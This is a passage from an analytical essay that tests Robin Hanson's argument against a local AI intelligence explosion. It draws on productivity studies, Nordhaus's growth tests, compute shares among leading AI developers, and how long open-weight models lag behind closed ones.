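That ratio compares the single best person with the single worst, so it is a poor measure of how far the best stand above the average, and one unlucky participant could change it greatly. Participants also worked under different conditions. Some debugged at a terminal while others had to wait for their results, and they used different kinds of programming language. The software author Steve McConnell argues that the data still show more than a tenfold gap after allowing for these faults. In 1999 the computer scientist Lutz Prechelt examined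 a larger set of experiments and compared the typical programmer in the fastest quarter with the typical one in the slowest. The ratios were mostly between 2 and 3, and rarely above 4. William Nichols of the Software Engineering Institute later studied 494 programmers who each wrote the same ten programs, and traced about half of the variation to individuals doing better on some programs than on others.

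The inequality depends on the ratio of a project's productivity to the average, which is smaller than the ratio between good and bad producers. If productivity is distributed symmetrically on a logarithmic scale, the first ratio is the square root of the second. On this assumption, a United States factory at the 90th percentile is about 1.4 times as productive as a typical one. The table converts such ratios into the share of world research that a project would need if its researchers were more productive than the average by the same factor.

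| Advantage over a typical producer | $p$ | Share of research needed |
|---|---|---|
| US factory at the 90th percentile | 1.4 | 42% |
| US factory that is the best of a thousand | 2.2 | 31% |
| Factory at the 90th percentile in China or India | at least 2.2 | at most 31% |
| Programmer typical of the fastest quarter | 1.4 to 1.7 | 37% to 41% |
| Programmer ten times as fast as an equally extreme slow one | 3.2 | 24% |
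| Whole project ten times as productive as the average | 10 | 9% |

The figure for the best of a thousand factories also depends on assuming a bell curve. Real distributions may have more extreme cases at the top, so the true figure could be higher.

On these numbers, ordinary differences in skill and management could let a project meet Hanson's condition only if it already had about a quarter of the world's research or more. A project with 1% would need a $p$ of 99, and none of the studies found a ratio close to that. But all of them measure how efficiently people do familiar work. A factory makes a known product, and Sackman's programmers solved a set problem. Hanson's condition concerns new ideas, where a few people may account for most of the value. A big laboratory would have trouble hiring thousands of such people. AI might remove that limit, because a developer can run as many copies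 of its best model as its chips allow.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017), the economist William Nordhaus looks for early signs of an intelligence explosion in data on the whole American economy. He defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. Computing had been getting cheaper by about 53% a year since 1940, but he argues that this alone proves little, because people also need goods such as food that computing can't supply, and so growth depends on how easily information can replace everything else in the economy.

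Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily firms switch between inputs when relative prices change. If the elasticity is above one and computers get cheaper, firms buy so many more that computers take up a growing share of total costs, and the economy's growth depends increasingly on its fastest-improving input. If it is below one, that share shrinks and the slow-improving inputs limit growth. In one simulation, Nordhaus kept the amount of labour constant, let information capital improve by 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years.

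He first checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the goods whose prices fell fastest. Across 89 categories of spending going back to 1929, consumers were shifting slightly away from those goods, which slowed growth by about 0.1% a year. He then ran six tests on production. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of them.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford, July 2026 |
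|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous | Dropped: hard to estimate |
| Productivity growth speeding up | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rising | Weakly positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Negative | Dropped: could go either way |
| Information capital a growing share of all capital | Weakly positive | Mild or strong on three measures |
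| Hidden productivity gains outside information technology | Negative | Dropped: hard to measure |

Nordhaus extrapolated the two positive trends and found that capital's share of income would not reach 80%, the level at which growth passed 20% in his simulation, until about 2100. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. He concluded that the singularity was not near. Hanson discussed the paper in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, and counted four of the six predictions as rejected.

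The Stanford group tracks twelve indicators, including real interest rates and electricity generation. It rates two as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral, and sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Output growth and productivity growth, which should move most in an explosion, are both rated neutral. The two strong ratings deserve some scepticism because the group compares recent data with the level each trend had reached in 2010, so an indicator that keeps rising as it did before modern AI can eventually count as strong evidence. The group says this is deliberate, and notes that the two indicators rated strong are continuing their historical trends.

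A negative result on the elasticity test would not be conclusive either. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which capital becomes more productive by accumulating data. Capital and labour can start out as complements, but the gains from data eventually let machines replace people task by task. Output then grows without bound in finite time, even if each extra piece of data is worth much less than the last.

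All of these tests concern the economy as a whole, which is the larger problem for Hanson's condition. Growth could reach 20% with a thousand companies sharing the gains equally, and one developer could out-innovate the rest of the world for a year or two before its discoveries had much effect on national income. Hanson also points out that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's simulation because the economy keeps replacing labour with capital, even though the rate of innovation never changes. So even a clear pass on every test would not establish that AI was improving itself.

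### Falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists, 2017) studies research directly. It defines research productivity as the percentage growth that research achieves divided by the effective number of researchers, which it estimates by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. Dividing by wages makes in-house software output meaningless as a measure of productivity, but it works here because the goal is to measure input.

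The main example in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or growth of around 35% a year. That pace held from 1971 to 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. The factor is 8 if research spending is counted more narrowly and 26 if it is counted more broadly. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. The paper also reports similar declines in research productivity for crop yields and medicine, and in more than 85% of the firms sampled. Matt Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews this evidence alongside other papers and concludes that innovation does mostly get harder.

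One objection is that whether progress is getting "harder" depends on the unit. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* notes that chops became about 32 million times as dense over 25 doublings. The next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first did, so it is not surprising that it takes 25 times as many researchers. Measured in transistors per researcher, productivity has risen enormously. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, and write that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The unit also matters for Hanson's condition. A leader that doubles the efficiency of an already efficient system gains much more in absolute terms than a follower that doubles that of a poor one, although both have made one doubling.

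Falling research productivity leaves $p$ unchanged if it affects everyone equally. It probably hurts a leader more, because the leader has already used up the easier ideas, which its followers can still find. That would tend to narrow the lead, which supports Hanson's doubts that a small project could pull away from everyone else.

In 1971, when Intel released its first microprocessor, it accounted for 0.4% of the semiconductor research spending that Bloom and colleagues counted. It would have needed a $p$ of about 250 to outdo everyone else combined. Its $p$ was almost certainly far lower, since it drew on techniques that other firms had developed, but that small share of research was enough for it to lead a new industry. By 2014 its research effort had grown 347-fold, compared with 8-fold for the whole industry on the same narrow measure. Chip density kept doubling at the old Moore's law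 rate, so if Intel began with a large advantage per researcher, it did not keep it as it grew.

Bloom and colleagues describe research done by people, whose number grows slowly. The chip industry took 43 years to increase its research effort 18-fold. A developer with AI systems that could replace its researchers might do that in months, though the extra workers would probably interfere with one another's work. Bloom and colleagues allow for this in an appendix by assuming that innovation rises with the number of researchers to the power of three quarters, so 18 times as many researchers produce about nine times as much innovation. If rivals had only their human staff, a developer doing a tenth of the world's research could go from average productivity per person to nine times the average, and its output would then just match the rest of the world's.

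## How concentrated software research is

The inequality is not much use without real values of $s$, a project's share of the world's research input. Economists commonly measure concentration by the largest company's share, the combined share of the top four, or the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share. The index ranges from near zero, for many tiny companies, to 10,000 for a monopoly.

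Suppose one company does 40% of an industry's research and six others do 10% each. The top-four share is 70% and the index is 40² + 6 × 10² = 2,200. In another industry, five companies do 20% each, so the top-four share is 80% and the index is 2,000. The two industries are about equally concentrated by the index, and the second is more concentrated by top-four share. But the largest company in the first industry could out-innovate all the others combined with a $p$ just above 1.5, while any company in the second would need a $p$ above 4, because the inequality depends only on the largest share. The other measures matter more if rivals keep secrets from one another, because then a leader with 40% is competing with six separate companies, each a quarter of its size.

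### Shares of research spending

The European Commission's *2025 Industrial Research & Development Investment Scoreboard* covers the 2,000 companies that spent the most on research and development in 2024, which account for over 90% of business research worldwide. They spent €1,446 billion, of which the software sector spent 24.9%, or about €360 billion. The Commission finds that spending is becoming more concentrated, largely because of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple.

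No company is close to dominating R&D investment. EUbusiness' *EU companies top US, China in R&D investment growth* (2024) reports that, in the previous edition, the top 50 companies made 40.1% of the investment, an average of 0.8% each. Even a company that spent ten times that average would have 8% of the total, and would need to be more than 11 times as productive as everyone else to match their combined output.

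The specialist AI developers spend less than the technology giants. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, puts OpenAI's research and development expenses at $19 billion in 2025, including about $8 billion for computing power. The $19 billion equals about 1.3% of the Scoreboard's total and 5% of its software sector, though this slightly overstates OpenAI's share because the Scoreboard figures are for 2024. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that is mostly shared AI research.

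### Shares of computing power

For AI, computing power is probably a better guide than money. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five large American developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers combined. It measures this in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total in operation worldwide at about 16 million, assuming that chips take three months to install. The table compares each developer first with the whole world and then with only the other four.

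| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share of world | $p$ needed | Share of the five | $p$ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 11% | 8.2 | 28% | 2.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 10% | 9.1 | 26% | 2.9 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 7% | 12 | 19% | 4.2 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 6% | 15 | 16% | 5.2 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 | 4% | 24 | 10% | 8.7 |

The five have a Herfindahl index of about 2,200, the same as the first invented industry. But their largest member has a 28% share, compared with 40% for the largest in that industry, so the condition is harder for it to meet.

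These figures are rough. Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI is 1.25 to 2.19 million, and if chips take six months to install, the world total falls to about 12 million. OpenAI's required $p$ against the world could therefore be from 4.5 to 12. The range for Google DeepMind is wider, at 1.0 to 2.6 million, because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips between AI research, advertising and other products. Google DeepMind may well have had more computing power than OpenAI.

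OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the chips they use. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. If Google took back everything it rents out and gave all its computing power to DeepMind, DeepMind would need a $p$ of only 3 against the entire world. Google would have to break many contracts to do that, including some with Anthropic.

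Shares can also move quickly through less drastic events. In May 2026 SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 holds about 280,000 H100-equivalents. On the end-2025 figures, that one transfer would cut the $p$ Anthropic needs against the other four from 4.2 to 3.2 and raise SpaceXAI's from 8.7 to about 16, without any improvement in either company's research ability.

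OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's tripled each year. If both rates continued, OpenAI would pass half of the world's total in a little over five years and could then meet the inequality with average productivity. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Once the leading developers had absorbed most of the supply, that spending would have to more than double each year for their computing power to keep growing fourfold.

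Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing faster than OpenAI's, which triples each year. Two companies can together come to control most of the world's AI chips without either one controlling more than half.

### Which research to count

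OpenAI's required productivity changes more with the choice of rivals than with any uncertainty about chips.

| Rest of the world means | OpenAI's share | $p$ needed |
|---|---|---|
| All large business researchers, by spending | 1.3% | about 80 |
| The software sector, by spending | 5% | 19 |
| All users of AI chips | 11% | 8.2 |
| All AI research, on the assumption below | 17% | 4.8 |
| The other four leading developers | 28% | 2.5 |

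The row for AI research needs an assumption because nobody knows how much of the remaining computing power goes to research. Much of it runs recommendation systems and other finished products. OpenAI put about half of its compute spending into research and development in 2025. If the other four did the same and the rest of the world put in a fifth, OpenAI would have 17% of all research compute. That share would fall to 11% if the rest of the world also put in half, and rise to 28% if it put in nothing.

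Hanson wrote about software innovation in general, which favours the broader definitions, since anyone who writes software might contribute a useful module. But a better payroll program does little to help a rival train a better model. If most improvement now comes from the training process, as the breadth of recent language models suggests, AI research is the more relevant comparison. The narrower definition also supports only a narrower conclusion. A company that out-innovated the other four would lead the world in building AI, but it would still have to turn that lead into an advantage in other kinds of software and, harder still, in weapons or manufacturing.

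Counting only five companies overstates how concentrated the research is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) doesn't yet cover Chinese developers, and it describes the leading ones as globally competitive with fewer resources. Epoch AI's newsletter also says that models like those from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models, are not too far behind in quality. A developer that stays close with much less computing power must either get more from each chip, in which case the leaders' $p$ is lower than it looks, or learn a lot from the leaders, in which case the leaders' discoveries leak.

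### What spending figures miss

The Scoreboard misses some software research, so it exaggerates the largest companies' shares of the total. Volunteers who maintain free software appear in no company's research budget, although AI developers build on their work. A bank that writes its own trading system may record its programmers' pay as an operating cost rather than as research. The Scoreboard also assigns each company to one sector, so a car maker's programmers count towards the automotive sector.

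Prices distort the figures too. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing, 42% of what OpenAI spent, but Epoch AI's central estimates give it 68% as much computing power at the end of the year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and many of its chips are cheaper designs from Amazon and Google. Google's costs are lower still, because it uses chips it designed itself and pays no cloud company a profit margin. Epoch AI thinks it may pay less than half the price of rented Nvidia chips, so a dollar of research spending at Google could buy over twice as much computing as a dollar at OpenAI.

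Pay has the opposite problem, because a company that doubles its researchers' salaries doubles that part of its budget without hiring anyone. Pay in shares is harder to measure, because accountants generally value shares at their price on the day they are granted. If the price then triples, the researchers have earned far more than the accounts show. The cost of buying a company for its people can be left out of the research budget altogether. In 2025 Meta spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in the head of Scale AI, a data company, and such a deal normally appears in the accounts as an investment.

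Headcounts would avoid the problem of pay, but companies draw the line around "researcher" differently. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised its AI laboratory "by far the greatest compute per researcher", and Epoch AI could not turn this into an estimate, partly because it did not know how many people Meta counts as researchers. The numbers matter because chips without people to plan experiments are worth little. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that combines the two inputs:

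$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

Suppose a developer has 11% of the world's research compute but only 2% of its AI researchers (the second figure is invented). If everyone else worked as one pooled laboratory, the developer would make about 4.6% as much progress as they did, and would have to become 22 times as productive to match them. Based on compute alone, it would have to become only 8 times as productive. But labour in the formula can be human or AI. If AI systems took over the research, the supply of labour would depend on chips, and the developer's share of labour would rise towards its share of compute.

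### Research, training and customers

Total computing power overstates research input because some of it is used to serve customers. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, compared with revenue of $16.3 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of that spending went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

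Anthropic released a more detailed breakdown in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July. Anthropic considers the estimate conservative because it leaves out work that improves both safety and capability. It adds that the 6% understates the effort because safety research tends to need less computing power than training a leading model.

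Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes describes it as the share of Anthropic's research compute that went to AI-driven research. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same release, describes it as the share of AI-driven research compute that went to safety. If IT之家 is right, the figure doesn't show how much of Anthropic's research compute went to AI-driven research.

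The safety share hardly matters for Hanson's condition, since removing 6% of one company's research input barely changes $s$. It would be far more useful to know how much went to experiments and how much to training finished models. "Research and development" normally includes both, but a final training run can occupy an enormous number of chips while testing few new ideas. A company could double its research budget by training one larger model, without testing more ideas. One week in July is also a small sample, and a single large training run could change the proportions.

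A developer could also increase its share of research compute by moving chips from serving customers to research. If OpenAI stopped serving customers and used all its chips for research, while the other four companies kept using half of theirs, its share of the group's research compute would rise from 28% to 44%. It would then need a $p$ of about 1.3 instead of 2.5. Anthropic has less to gain because it already spends most of its computing budget on research. Either company would lose the revenue that pays for the chips, which is the same trade-off Hanson saw in keeping innovations secret. A company that expected to win everything within months might accept the loss, particularly if investors agreed to cover it.

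### Whether innovation comes in lumps

All these calculations assume that a group's innovation is roughly proportional to its research. This is reasonable if progress consists of many small gains. Suppose the world makes 1,000 equally valuable improvements in a year, and a project with 10% of the research has a 10% chance of making each one. The project will make about 100, give or take ten, and almost certainly won't make 500. But if a single discovery accounted for 60% of the year's progress, the project would have a 10% chance of making it, and so of out-innovating everyone else combined that year with no advantage in productivity.

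Hanson has argued in a series of blog posts, summarised in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, that innovation is not this lumpy. His most concrete measure is citations. A few papers are cited very often, but they account for a fairly small fraction of all citations, and he found the same pattern in every academic field. He also described a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which speed and efficiency improved fairly smoothly and the biggest jumps contributed only a small part of the gain. He added that big ideas depend on many small insights, which helps to even out the pace of innovation.

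He accepted that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was a lump. It didn't fit the idea that every team makes equal progress all the time, but he thought it was in line with the lumpiness of computing over the previous 70 years. He said that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance might change his mind.

Citations are a weak test of how concentrated software research is. If their distribution looks the same in every field, it may reflect how academics cite one another more than how discoveries happen, and it can't show whether AI is lumpier than geology. Hanson partly concedes this, saying that lumpiness might vary by field "in some more fundamental sense". A citation also counts the same whether the cited idea made a model 1% better or ten times better, and a secret discovery gets no citations.

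One reply to Hanson is that language models have since provided the kind of example he asked for. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and Epoch AI says it and the other innovations behind leading language models have greatly improved systems for images, sound, biology and robotics. Few computing papers have mattered so much in so many areas. Hanson could answer that the transformer needed years of small improvements, and far more chips, before it produced anything like today's models. Both descriptions seem right, so the dispute is partly about how much of the later progress to credit to the original idea.

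For a local explosion, it matters more who gets to use a large discovery. Google published the transformer and Google's competitors built their companies on it, so a very large discovery gave its discoverer no lasting monopoly. A laboratory that made a comparable discovery today would have more reason to keep it secret. The next such discovery is much more likely to come from one of five well-funded laboratories than from any particular small team.

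Small improvements in AI models can also have sudden, large effects. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, amid a surge in demand for AI that can program and carry out long tasks, although its models did not become three times as good in that time. A modest improvement can make a model reliable enough for a job it previously couldn't do, and many customers then start using it at once. Something similar could happen inside an AI lab if its models became just good enough to run experiments unsupervised.

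### Starting large

The leading developers now start with a larger share of the world's resources than the tiny fraction Hanson's argument assumed. OpenAI needs to be about eight times as productive as everyone else when compared with all users of AI chips, and two and a half times as productive when compared with only the other leading developers. An eightfold gap is still well beyond those that economists find between ordinary producers. A gap of two and a half times is close to the advantage of the best American factory in a thousand over a typical one, so it is no longer absurd, but it would still be surprising among five companies that hire from the same pool of researchers and train similar networks on similar chips.

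Hanson's objection is therefore much weaker against a large company than against a small team, but the large-company scenario is also less alarming. In the AI Impacts interview, he said a sudden local explosion would justify preparing early because nobody could tell when or where it would start, so people would have to act before there was anything to see. Only a handful of companies could start a takeover from a tenth of the world's AI chips, and they rent data centres that satellites can photograph. Governments would know which companies to watch, but much less about what those companies were discovering.

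## How fast programming tools and AI models spread to rivals

A company that invents a better research tool gains on its rivals only while they lack it. If it sells the tool to everyone, the rest of the world speeds up too, and the company's share of innovation stays the same. If it keeps the tool to itself, rivals still tend to get it eventually.

### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool to ask when a firm could gain enough to change the world by keeping a tool to itself. In the 2008 exchange collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he says tools form cycles in which one type helps improve a second, the second helps improve a third, and the third helps improve the first. If the cycle is short and the help is strong, all the tools can improve together very quickly. He thinks such bursts usually run out soon, and that at most three in human history have been strong enough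 to change the growth rate of the world economy.

Engelbart called his team's version of this cycle bootstrapping. It never ran away, and Yudkowsky gives two main reasons.

One explanation is that Engelbart's tools helped with the wrong part of the work. Cutting and pasting is much easier on a screen than on a typewriter, but most of the effort of writing goes into thinking of good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated the typewriter's share of the effort tenfold, an expected gain of 20% was really 2%. Yudkowsky compares this with an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Running the compiler on itself makes it faster, but it still produces much the same code as before, so the gain comes only once. He calculates that even if the faster compiler had time to find extra improvements, a first gain of 20% would grow to 24%, then 24.8%, and never pass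 25%.

The other reason is that a small team gets most of its technology from outside. If a team makes 1% of the advances it uses and becomes 50% better at making them, its own progress speeds up by only 0.5%. Engelbart's team also had to buy its chips and electricity, which its private tools could not improve. Yudkowsky concludes that a company in this position can give its own people a 10% boost or sell the boost to everyone, but is unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world either way.

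Hanson objected that an office worker with modern computers is surely more than 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that only gains that lead to still better tools count, and he doubted that computer science would be terribly far behind if nobody had invented the mouse. Neither had a measurement. Today's coding tools weaken Yudkowsky's first reason, because a language model does some of the thinking as well as the typing. They weaken the second less, since most AI companies still buy or rent chips from suppliers that also serve their rivals.

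Engelbart's inventions spread slowly, even though nobody had kept them secret. TidBITS's *Douglas Engelbart* reported from a 1998 conference that the computers of the day closely resembled what he had demonstrated some thirty years earlier. The forecaster Paul Saffo, whose introduction opens *Bootstrapping Our Collective Intelligence* (Engelbart and Ruilifson, 1999), said the industry still hadn't figured out how to use some of those ideas.

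Other programming tools have spread at very different speeds. IBM released the FORTRAN language and its compiler for the 704 computer in 1957. By April 1958, over half of 26 surveyed sites with a 704 used FORTRAN for more than half of their problems. Git, a free program that tracks changes to code, came out in 2005. In Stack Overflow's annual survey, 69% of developers used it in 2015 and 87% in 2018. Git may have spread more slowly partly because a whole team has to switch version-control systems together, whereas a single programmer could start using FORTRAN.

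### Who uses AI coding tools

AI coding tools have spread faster than Git did. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) measured AI use from the code itself. To get human and AI code that did the same job, the researchers took Python functions that people had written in 2018, before capable models existed. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. They then trained a classifier on both kinds of code. Given one AI-written function and one human-written one, it scored the AI-written one as more likely to be AI about 96% of the time.

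They then ran the classifier on 31 million functions that programmers contributed to GitHub, a site that hosts much of the world's public code. By December 2024, AI was writing an estimated 30.1% of the functions from American contributors. The share was about 24% for German, 23% for French, 22% for Indian, 15% for Russian and 12% for Chinese contributors. The Chinese figure may be off because many programmers in China use a different site, Gitee.

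Coding agents, which carry out whole tasks instead of suggesting a few lines of code, have since become common. They often leave traces, such as configuration files or changes that name an agent as co-author. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15% to 19% of GitHub projects had such traces by mid-October 2025. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate of 22% to 29% for February 2026, and adds that agents proposed nearly a million changes to popular public projects in 2025. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at 26% to 33% by early April 2026, about three quarters higher than in mid-October.

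Those figures come from established projects, about 128,000 in the April count. Robbes and colleagues also examined 12,794 projects started since the end of August 2025 and found traces of agents in 72% to 76%. In the median new project that used agents, AI helped with close to 30% of changes, compared with 10% in the older ones.

The new projects are probably not typical, because a project entered the sample only if it had at least 100 recorded changes and 5,000 lines of code within a few months of its creation, which is much easier with an agent. On the other hand, many programmers use AI without leaving a trace, so the true share could be higher. Many of the new projects are tools for AI agents, so people are using coding agents to improve coding agents. Hanson described this kind of cycle, but here the work is public and every company can use the results.

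Survey figures are higher because they count programmers instead of code. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to, and about half of professional developers used them daily. Almost any company can buy access to a coding agent, but it will gain little unless its staff use the agent for much of their work and know how to get good results from it. Daniotti and colleagues estimate that a programmer who goes from no AI to 30% AI-written code makes only 2.4% more changes per quarter. They consider this estimate conservative, and cite a field experiment in which programmers with access to an AI tool made 13.6% more.

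Skill with these tools is harder to observe than use, but there is a hint of it in the new GitHub projects. About 35% of them had changed their agent configuration files more than 20 times, compared with 15% of older projects, so some teams are working hard to get better results. A company could therefore sell a tool to its rivals the same day its own staff got it and still benefit more than they did, at least until they learned to use it equally well.

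### How far behind other developers are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it possible to date the spread of AI capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well to the day an open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

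Kimi's lag grew because the best open model's lag increases by a day every day until somebody releases a better one. Users of open models therefore experience longer lags than those measured at release. If a model is 64 days behind at release and a successor replaces it 90 days later, its lag averages 109 days over those 90 days.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by calculating the lag for every day and taking the average. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind closed models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. In the four-month estimate, an open model has caught up once the closed model is no longer statistically better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months.

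Some of the apparent closeness may come from developers tuning their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones.

The lag also varies by skill. In cybersecurity, the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind closed models, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs.

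Government testers got slightly shorter lags in cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an earlier open model that Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months before. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched one from almost seven months before. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 about four months behind in cybersecurity, where it was comparable to a closed model from February 2026, but about six months behind overall, where it was comparable to one from December 2025.

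The leader has closer rivals than the open-weight developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day in February 2026 and scored 155.9 and 155.3 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 two weeks later, and Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April. The margin of error is several points either way, so the four were effectively level. Hanson's condition compares a project with everyone else, including these companies, whose public models lag one another by weeks rather than months.

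### Before the public release

Public models may not be the best ones a company has. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. OpenAI therefore had some version of the model nearly four months before customers could buy it, although it may have changed the model in the meantime. That gap is only a minimum, since staff presumably had the model before the announcement, and one case can't establish a typical delay.

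Internal use matters for Hanson's condition only if one company waits longer than its rivals. If two companies each use their new models privately for two months, the delays cancel out. If the leader waits four months and an open-weight developer publishes at once, the real lag is four months longer than the gap between their release dates, so a three-month gap would put the leader seven months ahead. Open-weight developers can wait too. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 24 October, 11 days before it published the weights.

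A company can also limit a model to a few selected users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. AISI ranked Mythos Preview's April results among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. It said the same of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which went on general sale on 23 April, so customers soon had access to that class of ability despite Anthropic's restrictions.

AISI warned in July that the short lags it had found didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump. Open models seem to have repeated it within the year. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Moonshot's model matched Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks. The lag from June to the release of Kimi's weights was about five months. Neither model completed the hardest network, so the test may not have measured the difference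 between them on the hardest tasks.

### From months to a lead in efficiency

A lag in months can be converted into a lead in software efficiency. If efficiency multiplies by $g$ each year, and a rival is $L$ years behind, then

$$\text{efficiency lead} = g^L$$

| Lag | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.04 times | 1.1 times |
| Three months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
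| Six months | 1.7 times | 3.2 times |
| One year | 3 times | 10 times |

At the slower rate, which is a little above the long-run rate of improvement in matching GPT-2, a rival could make up for a three-month lag with about a third more chips. But few open-weight developers have even as many chips as the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. For now, differences in computing power are much larger than any software lead these lags imply.

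An efficiency lead raises relative research productivity $p$ by a smaller factor than the lead itself, because research also needs labour. In Ryan Greenblatt's formula, progress rises with research compute to the power of 0.45. If more efficient software helps a company's experiments as much as a proportional increase in chips would, a lead of 1.7 times makes the company about 1.3 times as productive, and a tenfold lead makes it 2.8 times as productive. OpenAI needed a $p$ of 2.5 to match the other four leading developers combined, so a tenfold lead over them would be just enough. If AI also did the labour, and better software increased the supply of AI workers by the same factor, a tenfold lead would give a $p$ of ten, which would be enough to beat all other users of AI chips.

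If progress is tenfold a year, a company would need to be a year ahead of its rivals to have a tenfold lead. At the slower rate, it would need to be about two years ahead. The leading companies are much closer together than that today, but a tenfold lead could arise if progress sped up a great deal and the lag between them didn't shrink.

The table assumes that efficiency gains multiply steadily, which some people doubt. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that many of these gains come from fitting software to particular chips and model sizes, and that each such fit can save only a limited amount. Other advances, such as training on human feedback, make models more useful without saving computing power in any simple way. If this is right, a six-month lag could seriously limit what a rival's models can do but barely show up in a calculation of efficiency.

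### What shortens the lag and what lengthens it

In the 2008 debate, Hanson said the winner of a technological race finishes further ahead if competitors have very different resources, if a few design choices matter a lot, or if each win makes the next one easier. He said the lead shrinks if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if they depend on one another for supplies. He thought farming and industry had produced less one-sided results than the origin of life did, mainly because information leaked much more easily by then.

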